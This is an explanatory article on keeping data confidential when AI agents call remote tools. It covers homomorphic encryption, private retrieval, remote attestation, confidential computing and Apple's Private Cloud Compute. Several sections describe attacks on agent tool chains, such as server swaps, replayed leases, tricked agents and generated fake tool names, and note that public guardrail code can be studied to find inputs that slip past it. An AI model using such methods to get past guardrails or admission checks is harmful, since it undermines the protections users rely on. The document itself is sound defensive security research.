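2. **Encrypt.** To encrypt a number x, the firm picks a random number r and computes (1 + 35x) · r³⁵. It keeps only the remainder after dividing by 35², which is 1,225. With r = 2, the number 13 becomes 858. With r = 3, the number 8 becomes 292.
3. **Compute.** The operator multiplies the ciphertexts. 858 × 292 is 250,536, which leaves a remainder of 636 after division by 1,225.
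4. **Decrypt.** The firm uses its primes to calculate two more secret numbers. One is 12, the smallest number that both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1 divide. The other is 3, because 3 × 12 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 35. It raises 636 to the 12th power, which leaves 246 after division by 1,225. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 7, and 7 × 3 = 21.

The operator has added 13 and 8 without seeing either number or the sum. The method works because (1 + 35 · 13)(1 + 35 · 8) equals 1 + 35 · 21 plus a multiple of 1,225, which disappears when the operator takes the remainder. Raising the result to the 12th power removes the random part.

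The random numbers stop the operator from encrypting its own guesses and comparing them with what it received. Without them, it could test every listed company's name in seconds. The public number must also be much larger than 35, which anyone can split into 5 and 7. For a standard level of security, *ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) gives a size of 3,072 bits, which is more than 900 digits.

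A language model looking for contradictory clauses has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other as well as add them. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both operations. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further computation, and a slow step called bootstrapping restores it. Programmers must also replace some of the model's functions with approximations built from additions and multiplications.

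### Private lookups

Many tools only look things up, and these can use private information retrieval, which takes less computation and lets a client fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. Suppose a register holds three entries, 4, 17 and 30, and the firm wants the second. It sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0. The operator multiplies each entry by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, which gives an encryption of 0 · 4 + 1 · 17 + 0 · 30 = 17. In this basic version the operator has to process every entry, because it could skip one only if it knew that the firm did not want it.

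The formal requirement is that, for any two entries i and j and any practical test A that the operator might run on a query,

|P(A(query for i) = 1) − P(A(query for j) = 1)| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. The operator can no more tell the two queries apart than the firm could tell an honest contract checker from a copying one.

Private retrieval is fast enough for everyday use. Mahdavi and colleagues report a speed of 3 gigabytes per second on a one-gigabyte database, so a lookup takes about a third of a second. Apple uses the technique to check web addresses against a list of adult sites when parents have set restrictions on a child's phone.

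Encrypting a query does not hide who sent it. For a service that identifies incoming calls, Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* describes a relay that hides the phone's network address and a login method that does not identify the user. When a phone looks up landmarks in photos, it has to indicate which part of the database to search, to save the server work. That choice is a clue to what the photo shows, so Apple has phones mix fake queries with the real ones.

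An agent chooses each step after seeing the last result, so the number of lookups it makes can depend on what it finds. *PILLAR* (2026), which applies private retrieval to document search, proves its privacy guarantee for a series of queries whose number depends only on public settings. If the law firm's agent looked up a company and then, because of what it found, three directors, the number of lookups alone would reveal something. To prevent this, the agent would have to make the same number of lookups every time, adding dummy ones when it needed fewer.

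### A draft standard for encrypted MCP tools

*Ciphertext-Based AI Inference Tool Design for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Li and Tu, 2026) proposes a way for agents to call tools that work on ciphertext. Its example is an image classification tool.

1. The user's side gives the remote server an evaluation key, which allows computation but not decryption. The server stores it for later calls.
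2. The agent asks a local MCP server to encrypt a file. It passes only the file's location, so the image never appears in an MCP message.
3. The agent uploads the ciphertext in pieces of, for example, up to 32 mebibytes, because one encrypted image can take up hundreds of megabytes. It then calls the remote tool.
4. The remote server runs its model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result. The sample reply lists a computing time of 57.1 seconds.
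5. The local server decrypts the result and hands it to the agent.

The proposal assumes an "honest-but-curious" operator, which runs the protocol correctly but may store or study whatever it receives. It explicitly excludes fully malicious tools and compromised agents. It also assumes the agent runs on the user's device or inside the company's network. An agent running on a platform's machines, as when Claude calls tools from Anthropic's cloud, would expose the decrypted result to the platform.

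The document is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026, which means its two authors submitted it and no standards body has endorsed it. It is informational and expires on December 31, 2026. Several parts are still unwritten, including the messages for delivering the evaluation key, so two companies could not build compatible software from this version alone.

### What encrypted computation costs

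*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of cryptographic methods at a factor of 100 to 10,000. That range also covers multi-party computation, which splits the data among several servers so that none can read it alone. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines the two methods, reports a larger slowdown, of about 30,000 times. At that rate, BERT-base, a small language model that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds on an A100 graphics chip, would take a little over two minutes.

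Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an encrypted version of BERT-base in 24.6 seconds on one A100, down from about ten minutes for an earlier implementation of the same method. That is still roughly 5,500 times slower than the 4.5 milliseconds *EncFormer* reports for an unencrypted run, though the two test set-ups may differ.

They also tested Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on a private input of 128 tokens, or about 100 words. Processing it took 94.5 seconds on one H100, a newer chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight, not including the time to write an answer. At the faster rate, processing a 40,000-word merger agreement in 100-word pieces would take almost three hours. The model would also miss contradictions between distant clauses because it would process each piece separately.

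Specialized designs can be much faster. *CipherGenome* (2026) runs a model for genetic sequences in 3.8 times the time it takes without protection, but the customer needs its own graphics chip. A more general approach in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) took 1.86 hours to process a single input. An operator would have to redesign its tool to get close to CipherGenome's speed, and a small software company may not have the expertise.

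### What encryption guarantees

Homomorphic encryption prevents the operator, the cloud host and any other company that receives the ciphertext from reading the content, even if they are dishonest. The firm still has to trust its own software, keep its key secret and rely on a mathematical problem staying hard. According to *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, that problem is ring learning with errors for Apple's scheme. If someone solved it, an operator that had stored old ciphertexts could read them without the firm noticing. This risk is small for data about a merger that becomes public in three months, but larger for medical records, which stay sensitive for longer.

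Encryption does not guarantee a correct result. In the payment example, the operator could multiply 636 by an encryption of 1, and the firm would decrypt 22 instead of 21. Li and Tu recommend authentication codes or signatures for messages. These would expose tampering on the network but not an operator that ran the wrong model. A dishonest operator could also return a crafted ciphertext and watch whether the agent accepts the result or tries again. Each reaction can reveal a little about the hidden data, so the firm should not let the operator see how its agent responds.

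The operator still learns who called and when. Under the MCP draft, requests carry a client identifier, a session identifier and an access token. If the law firm's account suddenly makes dozens of calls on a Sunday night, the operator may guess that a deal is close.

Some tools cannot work on ciphertext. A tool that files the merger with a competition authority has to deliver text that officials can read, and one that books a meeting room has to give the hotel a name and a date. For these tools, and for large language models that would run too slowly on encrypted data, hardware isolation is an alternative that takes less computation, because the server can process readable text inside a shielded part of the processor.

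## What remote attestation proves about a tool server

Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a shielded area that keeps its code and data out of reach of the rest of the machine. Before the law firm relies on one, it needs evidence that the contract checker runs in a TEE and that the program inside is the one the operator described. Remote attestation is meant to supply this evidence in a signed report, which the agent's software checks before sending the draft.

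### From the challenge to the connection

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the usual vocabulary for attestation, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state, in this case the operator's server. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party acts on the result, and here that is the agent's software, which decides whether to send the draft. A typical exchange has seven steps:

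1. **Measure.** As the server loads the contract checker, it computes a hash of the code and settings. A hash is a short string that changes completely if even one character of the input changes. This hash is the measurement.
2. **Challenge.** The agent's software sends the server a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. **Sign.** The hardware puts the measurement and the random number in a report and signs it with a protected key.
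4. **Trace the signature.** The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to a root key that it already trusts, usually the chip maker's.
5. **Compare.** The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash that the approved version of the checker should produce.
6. **Match the connection.** The verifier confirms that the report belongs to the encrypted connection that will carry the draft.
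7. **Decide.** The agent sends the draft only if every check succeeds.

A server loads in stages, and each stage can measure the next before starting it. The firmware measures the boot loader, for example, and the boot loader measures the operating system. One common method keeps a running hash. If cᵢ is the i-th component to load, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings, then

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

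The final value depends on every measured component and on their order. But if the operating system starts the contract checker without measuring it, the checker doesn't affect the value, so a genuine report can still fail to cover the tool.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report, but it shows only that the hardware signed the report after receiving that number. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in the report may be much older, for instance from when the machine started. An attacker who takes over the running checker through a bug may also leave its measurement unchanged, because the measurement is a hash of what the machine loaded.

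The firm also has to decide whose verifier to trust. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport" model, in which the operator gets a result from a verifier and shows it to customers, and a "background-check" model, in which the customer forwards the evidence to a verifier. The firm can also run the verifier itself, so that it has one fewer party to trust.

### Why the connection matters

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, authenticates a server's network identity but gives no assurance about its software or hardware (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, 2026). An operator could keep an honest contract checker in a TEE to answer attestation challenges while an ordinary server next to it received the drafts. The web address and the hardware report would both be genuine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services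 in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires TLS authentication and attestation to authenticate the same endpoint.

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose to link the report to the connection with a binding value:

binding value = Hash(public key ‖ exported value)

Both ends of the connection derive an exported value from the connection's secrets and the challenge, so it differs from one connection to the next. The hardware signs a binding value, which depends on the exported value, as part of the report, and the agent's software computes the binding value separately. If the report came from another connection, the two binding values do not match. The report must also contain a hash of the public key in the server's certificate, as evidence that the TEE controls the matching private key.

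On its own, this protocol guarantees only that the TEE has the key. Sardar and colleagues list what else must be true: the TEE must have generated the key, the key must never leave it, and the software that handles the connection must run inside the TEE and not leak the connection's secrets. The firm can check some of this only by reading the code. The proposal is an individual draft from November 2026, although a standard for attested TLS connections is among an IETF working group's first milestones.

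Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, a version that needs no changes to the server's application. It holds back the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. In their tests, it completed one-kilobyte requests in less than half the time taken by a design that puts one encrypted tunnel inside another.

Relays such as Cloudflare's complicate this check, and the agent's platform may too. If a relay decrypts the traffic, the agent's connection ends at the relay, and the operator has to add another layer of encryption that only the TEE can remove. When Claude calls the contract checker from Anthropic's cloud, Anthropic's software makes the connection, so the firm has to rely on Anthropic to run the check.

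With these conditions in place, attestation can distinguish an honest checker from a copying one even if their answers are identical, because the two have different measurements. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a copying operator has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false report that passes, and that a firm initially puts the probability of copying at 10%. After one successful check, the firm should lower that probability to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. This assumes that the firm knows the honest program's measurement.

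### From a hash to readable source code

Nobody can tell what a program does from its measurement, a string of perhaps 64 characters. If the operator supplies the reference value, a match shows only that the server runs the program the operator chose. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, describe an attack in which a software vendor delivers the reference value of a malicious program. The customer can confirm that the program is authentic but cannot inspect its code. Firmware and operating system vendors could carry out the same attack, since their code is also part of the measurement.

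Reproducible builds solve this for software with public source code. A build process turns source code into the file that the machine runs. Ordinary builds of the same source often differ slightly, because they may include the time of the build or depend on the version of a tool. A reproducible build produces an identical file from the same source regardless of who builds it or where, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in a guide to its own TEEs. The firm, or someone it trusts, can download the checker's source, build it, compute the measurement and compare it with the report.

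This takes work because every tool in the build has to be predictable. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) describes adapting Intel's toolkit for SGX, one type of TEE, to the Nix package manager so that any user could repeat the build.

*Attestable builds* (2025) offers an alternative for programs that are hard to build reproducibly. The build runs in a TEE, which first records a hash of the source. The hardware then signs a certificate that links this hash to the finished file. The prototype added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds 14% longer. Customers no longer have to repeat the build, but they depend on the hardware for the build as well as for the running server.

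A public log can keep an operator from showing different programs to different customers. The log accepts new entries, but nobody can quietly change or remove old ones. If the agent's software rejects any measurement missing from the log, the operator cannot run a special copying version for one law firm without publishing its hash. Somebody still has to notice the new entry and read the code behind it. Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs AI services in TEEs, describes a complete chain of public code, automated builds, a public log and a check by the customer's software.

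The Python package registry, PyPI, has a working example of the link between a package and its source code. For version 0.2.0 of a security program called cMCP, PyPI's *cMCP* lists the package's hash, the exact version of the source code and the numbers of the public log entries that connect them. A machine hosted by GitHub built the package, so a customer who doesn't repeat the build has to trust GitHub. The log entries are about a file on a download page, so a customer also needs a hardware report to know whether a particular server is running that file.

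### What remains if the source is secret

If the contract checker's operator refused to publish its code, attestation would still show whether the program had changed since the previous call. If the agent's software required a public log, attestation would also show that the firm was getting a version the operator had recorded there. An outside reviewer could read the code in confidence and publish the measurement of the version it had examined. The firm would then know that the reviewed version was running, but it would have to trust the reviewer's opinion of it.

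An unchanged measurement is weak evidence if no one has reviewed the code. The checker may have been copying drafts since the first day, and an unchanged measurement would show only that it still runs the same code.

An operator could also publish a small outer program and keep the checker secret. The outer program would load the checker and control its access to files and the network, much as Lampson's supervisor controlled a confined program. The firm would have to examine only the outer program, but any flaw in that program could let the checker send the draft out.

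### Signatures on an operator's own claims

Some proposals for MCP use the word "attestation" for a signed statement that involves no measurement. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a short document that a server publishes at a fixed web address. It gives the server's name, publisher and version number, and specifies the most sensitive class of data the server may receive. Someone signs it in advance with a key that the agent's software already trusts.

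The agent's software checks that the signer is known and may vouch for this class of data, and that the signature is valid. If the document lists permitted web addresses, the server's address must be among them. A separate list limits which tools the agent may use. In one test, Metere had a language model invent 27,025 tool names and 14,378 documents to try to get past these checks, and the software rejected all of them. This was expected, because the software accepts only exact tool names and the model had no trusted signing key.

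These checks help against impostors and against agents that attackers have tricked into using a dangerous tool, but Metere states that they do not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. The document also has no expiry date of its own. If the operator replaced the contract checker with a version that copies contracts, the same document would still pass the next day.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes "cryptographic tool attestation", in which the server signs a hash of the tool's definition together with its version, the time and a hash of its dependencies. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented the design, and they acknowledge that it would miss a change to the code behind an unchanged description.

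| | Signed statement | Hardware report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | A person or company | The server's hardware |
| What the signature covers | A name, description, version number or data class | A hash of the code and settings that the machine measured |
| The operator swaps the code | The old statement still passes | The measurement changes, if it covers that code |
| The operator lies about what the code does | The statement passes | The report passes, unless someone has read the code |

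A customer who sees the label "attested MCP server" should therefore ask who signed the attestation and what the signature covers. Tool servers inside TEEs exist, at least as products. Oasis' *Confidential MCP Servers for Agents* describes a company, Heurist, that is building them. But a customer who knows only that a server runs in a TEE still does not know which program it runs.

### Checking the server at every call

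A server that passes a check in the morning may be running different code by the afternoon. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for tools that use OAuth, because a login does not control which program carries out the request. After the login, the operator may return to an older version with a known flaw or route requests through an undeclared company. Ding and colleagues call this the "post-authorization execution trust gap".

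Their system issues a lease, a short-lived permit for one specific call or a narrow set of calls:

1. The agent's software records the limits of the call, including the tool, the operation, the permitted inputs and any other services that may take part.
2. A verifier checks the state of the server that should handle the call and signs a dated result.
3. A lease issuer combines this result with the OAuth login and the limits. It ties the lease to a key held by the caller, so that a copied lease is useless to anyone else.
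4. A gate on the provider's side checks the login, the lease, the caller's key, the age of the verifier's result and the request itself. Only then does the tool run.

For important operations, the lease can also require a signed receipt of what the server did. Low-stakes calls can keep using OAuth alone.

Ding and colleagues compared five modes on four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of attack, with ten repetitions of each. All the harmless tasks succeeded in every mode.

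| Mode | What it checks besides access | Attacks blocked | Time within which 95% of normal calls finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth-only | Nothing | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Attest-on-connect | The server's state, once, at connection | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Stateful LP (least privilege) | The tool, inputs, order of steps and declared services | 83% | 11.06 ms |
| Capability-only | A short-lived permit with limits on the request | 67% | 11.57 ms |
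| ACLE-MCP | All the checks in the lease | 100% | 15.34 ms |

These results are weaker evidence for attestation than the ranking suggests. Most of the attacks misused requests, for example by calling the wrong tool or changing the order of steps, and Stateful LP blocked five of the six kinds of attack without examining the server's state. Differences of a few milliseconds may also be noise, since the full system was faster than the mode that checked the server only once.

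The ablation tests, which remove one part of the system at a time, are more informative. They used 190 attack attempts that the complete system blocked.

| Part removed | Attempts blocked | What got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 190 | Nothing |
| Proof that the caller holds the right key | 170 | Replayed tokens and leases moved to another client |
| Limit on the age of the server check | 170 | Servers swapped after the check, and reused old results |
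| Server check and its link to the lease | 160 | Compromised, substituted or mismatched servers |
| Limits on other services | 160 | Undeclared relays and access to internal cloud data |
| Receipts | 150 | Missing, forged or mismatched receipts |

Removing any one part let through the attacks that part was designed to stop. This confirms that the parts work as intended in the prototype and that none duplicates another. Ding and colleagues constructed the attacks themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the system would resist other kinds of attack.

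They also varied the maximum age at which the gate would accept the verifier's result. A limit of 50 milliseconds blocked every simulated swap between the check and the call, 500 milliseconds blocked 60%, and 5,000 milliseconds blocked none. These figures depend on how soon the simulated swaps took place, so 50 milliseconds is not a safe limit in general. Birkholz and colleagues note more broadly that a server's state can always change just after it produces its evidence, and that a time limit only narrows the gap.

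The main experiments simulated the attestation, the OAuth logins and the proof of the caller's key. A separate test checked signed reports from a software imitation of a TPM, a security chip that stores measurements, but did not tie every detail about the server to those reports. The time figures therefore don't include the time real hardware attestation would take.

The law firm would have a more basic problem with ACLE-MCP, because the design assumes the gate is trustworthy but leaves it under the control of the provider or its platform. The guarantee also fails if the provider offers any path around the gate. ACLE-MCP can help an honest operator whose server has been hacked or misconfigured, but a dishonest operator could change the gate. The gate also has to inspect a request before it can refuse it, so even if it detects a swap and the tool does not run, the draft has already reached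 the operator's side. An attested connection that ends inside the TEE would suit the firm better, because a replacement server would not have the connection's keys.

### An attested gateway in front of the tool

cMCP, the program in the registry example, attests a gateway between the agent and its tools. The agent sends each call to the gateway, which compares it with written rules and then allows it, blocks it or removes part of the content. The gateway can run in a TEE and produce a signed record of the calls and decisions. The law firm could use it to block any call that contains the target's name and later prove to its client which rules were in force.

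The contract checker is outside this arrangement. *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the project's own description, lists the tool server as a separate component outside the TEE, and Siddique describes extending attestation to it as later work. The gateway records that the call took place, but not what the operator did with the draft after receiving it.

The project's settings also show why a customer should check what a valid report contains. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs forbidden calls but still forwards them. In software mode, it signs its records without any hardware proof. The package page from June 2026 mentions only a hash of the rules in the hardware report, while the later description adds the gateway's installed code and configuration. A verifier that checked only the rules could miss that the gateway was not enforcing them.

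By default, cMCP treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours, so a customer who expects a check at every call would have to change the setting. In the ACLE-MCP test, even a five-second limit stopped none of the swaps. The two limits are not directly comparable, though, because cMCP attests its own gateway and repeats the attestation whenever it reloads its rules.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls for unsafe content. Users of an agent on someone else's server cannot see whether it has one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting the guardrail in an outer program whose code is public, the same kind of program that an operator who wants to keep code private could use. The developer's private agent loads into the outer program afterwards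 and does not appear in the measurement.

The outer program computes d = Hash(x, r) from the user's input x and the agent's response r. The hardware signs d together with the measurement. The user can then check that this guardrail program produced this response to this input, without seeing the private agent.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on AWS, where the signature traces to Amazon, the cloud host, rather than to a separate chip maker. The check detected all 10 attempts to change a guardrail, all 100 to change a report, and all 100 to change a response. Running in a TEE made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about $0.01 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent.

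Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising this as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. Its code is also public, so a malicious developer can study it to find inputs that get past it. A bug in the outer program might let the private agent bypass the guardrail, for example by running its own commands inside the TEE. To reduce this risk, Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text instructions that cannot run as code.

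The system also does not assume the user's input is secret from the developer, who typically relays messages between the user and the agent. So even if a contract checker had a valid proof of this kind and a good guardrail, its operator could still read every draft.

### A server that openly keeps every draft

Imagine that the operator publishes the complete source code of its contract checker, and that the main part has three lines:

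```
save_to_archive(draft)
errors = find_errors(draft)
return errors
```

The server runs in a genuine TEE, its build is reproducible, and its measurement is in a public log. The agent's software sends a fresh challenge and receives a correctly signed report that belongs to the current connection and whose measurement matches the published code. The operator still keeps the draft, even though every check succeeds.

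The attestation correctly establishes that this program is running. To conclude that the draft is safe, the firm also needs to know that the program does not store or forward it, and it can learn that only from the code. Birkholz and colleagues draw a related distinction between trustworthiness, a quality of a system, and trust, a choice someone makes about it. If the agent's software accepts any server with a valid report, it trusts the server without any check of what the program does.

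Attestation still helps in this example, because a programmer who read the published code would find the first line before the firm sent anything. Without attestation, the operator could leave that line out of the published code and still run it.

Real code is rarely this easy to read. A library might log the request whenever an error occurs. The program might fetch a setting after it starts, which would let the operator turn on storage without changing the measurement. It might also send the draft to another company's language model. The firm could find that transfer by reading the code, though not from the replies. However, the attestation report would not cover the other company's server.

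Updates raise the same problem. If the operator adds the storage line in a new version, the measurement changes. Software that accepts only the version the firm has reviewed will refuse to send the draft. Software that accepts every version in the public log will send it, and the firm may not notice the added line until someone reads the new code. Strict checking is safer, but the contract checker will stop working after each update until somebody has reviewed the new version.

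## What confidential computing hides from the operator

Once the agent's software has checked an attestation report, the firm knows which program will receive the draft. A TEE can stop the cloud host, which owns the machine, from reading the draft while the program works on it. Whether it also stops the operator depends on the program, which the operator chose.

### How the processor shuts out the host

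A cloud host runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. Each behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program known as the hypervisor gives it a share of the memory and processor time. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can read and change anything inside these machines. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's server processors remove that power:

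1. A small security processor on the same chip creates a random key for each protected virtual machine. The hypervisor has no way to obtain the key.
2. Circuits between the processor cores and the memory encrypt data on its way out and decrypt it on its way back. A hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext.
3. When the hypervisor takes over, for instance to deliver network traffic, the chip first encrypts the values that the virtual machine was working on.
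4. The chip keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. If the hypervisor swaps two pages or restores an old one, the protected machine can detect the change.

The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can shut it down at any time. It can also observe how much data goes in and out, and when.

AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA each shield a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's older SGX shields only a selected part of one application, called a process enclave, and leaves the operating system outside. An enclave contains much less code to review, but developers have to split their program to fit it, and its protected memory is small. An operator can move an existing server into a confidential virtual machine almost unchanged, but then the operating system and every background service share the shielded area with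 the contract checker, and a flaw in any of them could expose the draft.

None of these covers a separate graphics chip, where a language model normally runs. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have a confidential mode that protects their own memory and encrypts data sent to and from the main processor. TDX or SEV-SNP must still protect the rest of the program.

### The tenant's protection and the user's

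The contract checker's operator is a tenant, meaning a customer of the cloud host. Confidential virtual machines protect tenants from hosts. Forough and colleagues identify the main adversary as whoever controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the physical machine. But the law firm needs protection from the tenant, which supplied the program that reads the draft.

Encrypted memory doesn't prevent the operator from seeing the draft. The chip decrypts the draft for the code inside the virtual machine, and the operator chooses that code. Asad and colleagues list the tenant's own code among the design's trusted components. If the contract checker sent every draft to the operator's database, the chip would handle it as ordinary network traffic.

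An operator that doesn't plan to copy drafts may still be able to read them. Its staff may have a remote login for repairs, and its error logs may contain pieces of contracts. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. An administrator can use a standard Kubernetes command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data with full privileges, even while the memory encryption is working correctly.

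The proposed remedy is to give decryption keys only to an attested application, not to the whole virtual machine, and to disable memory dumps in its operating system. This shuts out the administrator, but the tenant writes the policy specifying which application gets the keys, so a dishonest operator could use its own policy to approve a version of the contract checker that copies the contracts.

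An operator can therefore truthfully advertise confidential computing while its employees read the drafts. The firm still gains some protection, because the host's staff and other tenants lose access. In the merger example, the large cloud company could no longer leak the drafts, but the small software company still could.

### Conditions that would restore confinement

A TEE can restore confinement if the program inside leaves the operator no way to reach the data. The chip and the attested code then share the role of Lampson's supervisor. The chip keeps the host out, but it can't distinguish a reply to the law firm from a message to the operator, so the attested code has to control what data leaves the TEE.

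| Condition | Lampson's rule | What it requires of the contract checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound hardware | The customer must trust the supervisor | The chip maker has not leaked its keys, and nobody has broken the chip |
| A checked measurement | The trusted supervisor must be the one in charge | The agent's software compares the report with a version the firm accepts |
| Inspectable code | Transitivity: a program must be trusted or confined | An independent reviewer has read the checker, or an outer program that confines it |
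| No storage between calls | Memorylessness | The draft disappears once the firm has its list of errors |
| No outward connection except to the caller | Total isolation, relaxed by transitivity | The language model runs inside the TEE, or inside another that meets the same conditions |
| No administrator access | The supervisor must not help a program leak | The server has no remote login, debugging tool or memory dump |
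| No silent updates | Confinement applies to each execution | A new version has a new measurement, and the agent's software refuses it until someone has reviewed it |

The operator doesn't have to publish the checker itself if an attested outer program can confine it. Forough and colleagues cite Ryoan, an earlier research system that used SGX to sandbox programs processing secret data.

Lampson's masking rule is also needed, because a secret checker could still signal through the bill or its running time. Suppose it runs for 40 seconds if the draft names a listed company and 20 seconds if it doesn't. The operator could tell which happened from the processor usage that the cloud host reports. A flat fee prevents signalling through the bill. To hide the running time, the outer program would have to keep the processor busy for the same period on every call. It would also have to pad replies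 to a fixed length.

Suppose the operator moves its existing contract checker into a confidential virtual machine and changes nothing else. The checker logs requests that cause errors, forwards each draft to another company's language model, and installs updates every night. Two engineers have remote logins. The draft is safe from the cloud host but can still reach the engineers, the log and the other company, so four of the seven conditions fail.

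A rebuilt checker could meet all of these conditions. The operator would install a language model on a GPU that supports confidential computing, remove the logins and the log, and publish the code that controls storage and network access. The agent's software would connect only if the server's measurement matched that of the reviewed code, and it would send the draft over a connection that ends inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The checker would return the errors it found and erase the draft.

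That version would prevent both the operator and the host from reading the draft, provided that the hardware is sound and the reviewers missed nothing. The firm would see any change to the code before sending anything. But if a reviewer overlooked a line that leaks text, or someone broke the chip's security, the report would still look normal and the firm would see no sign of the leak.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

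Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, aims to meet nearly all of these conditions. It handles requests that are too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. Apple writes the software and, in the original version, also makes the chips and owns the data centers, so it is both the operator and the host. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that even its own administrators cannot read a request.

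A request goes through these steps:

1. The device receives a list of servers, which Apple calls nodes, that are probably free to handle the request.
2. It checks each node's certificate and attested measurement, and accepts only software that appears in a public log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only the accepted nodes can read it. The machines that distribute traffic do not have the keys.
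4. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the device's network address from Apple.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Several features correspond to the conditions for confinement. The nodes have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of reviewed measurements and log entries can leave them. They run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while they are running. The storage keys change randomly at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. Between restarts, the software has to delete each request itself, and it periodically replaces the areas of memory that handled user data.

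Apple also tries to prevent attacks on particular people. The machines that choose the nodes don't know whose request they are handling, and only a small group of nodes can read each request. Someone who took over one node could read a small share of all requests but could not pick out those from a particular lawyer. This would hinder an operator that copies only law firms' documents, though the text of a draft may identify the firm.

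### What outsiders could check

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, along with tools for running it on a Mac. According to AppleInsider, it offers researchers up to $1 million for showing that they can run their own code with any privileges they choose. The published images contain machine code, which is much harder to read than source code, and Apple publishes the source for only some security-critical parts. It also gives itself up to 90 days after logging a version to release the image, so a device could send data to a version that no outsider had yet examined. The log entry would help trace a harmful version later, but would not stop it from reading requests in the meantime.

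Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called Apple's design far better than many existing ones but questioned how widely its promise of statelessness applies. The promise can hold while the nodes only answer requests, but if Apple also used them to train models on user data, they would have to retain that data. The only use Apple's announcement describes is answering requests.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that a device's check shows only that a node reports an authorized measurement. Trust in the promise to delete each request therefore depends on what people find when they inspect the software.

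The most detailed outside study is *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* by Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026). They reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and built a way to send their own requests, an ability Apple does not offer to other developers. They found that the devices used the published protocol. But outsiders cannot rebuild the published images from source, because Apple provides neither the full source code nor reproducible builds.

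They found several flaws in the tokens that authorize requests. A device exchanges a long-lived token for batches of one-time tokens that should not be traceable to each other.

| What Apple's design calls for | What Dittmar and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can link one-time tokens to each other | An extra value stored with each token can link it to the device's long-lived token |
| Each one-time token works once | The same token worked between two and five times |
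| The service checks that both tokens belong together | Tokens from two different devices worked together |
| The node checks the long-lived token's signature | The node accepted tokens whose signature had been overwritten with zeros |

These flaws don't let Apple or anyone else read requests in transit. Linking tokens is the most serious privacy risk, but only the node that processes a request receives everything needed to do it. The missing signature check is more worrying for anyone relying on inspection, because the published source code contains the check but the live service apparently skipped it. A reviewer who had read only the source would have wrongly concluded that the service performed the check. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

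Dittmar and colleagues also confirmed that PCC's answers do not depend on a user's earlier requests. A stateless service should behave this way, but as with the two contract checkers, we cannot confirm from the replies that the requests were deleted.

### Moving the service to Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that Apple's new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model. Google now hosts the PCC requests processed on Google Cloud, while Apple remains the operator and controls which software its devices accept.

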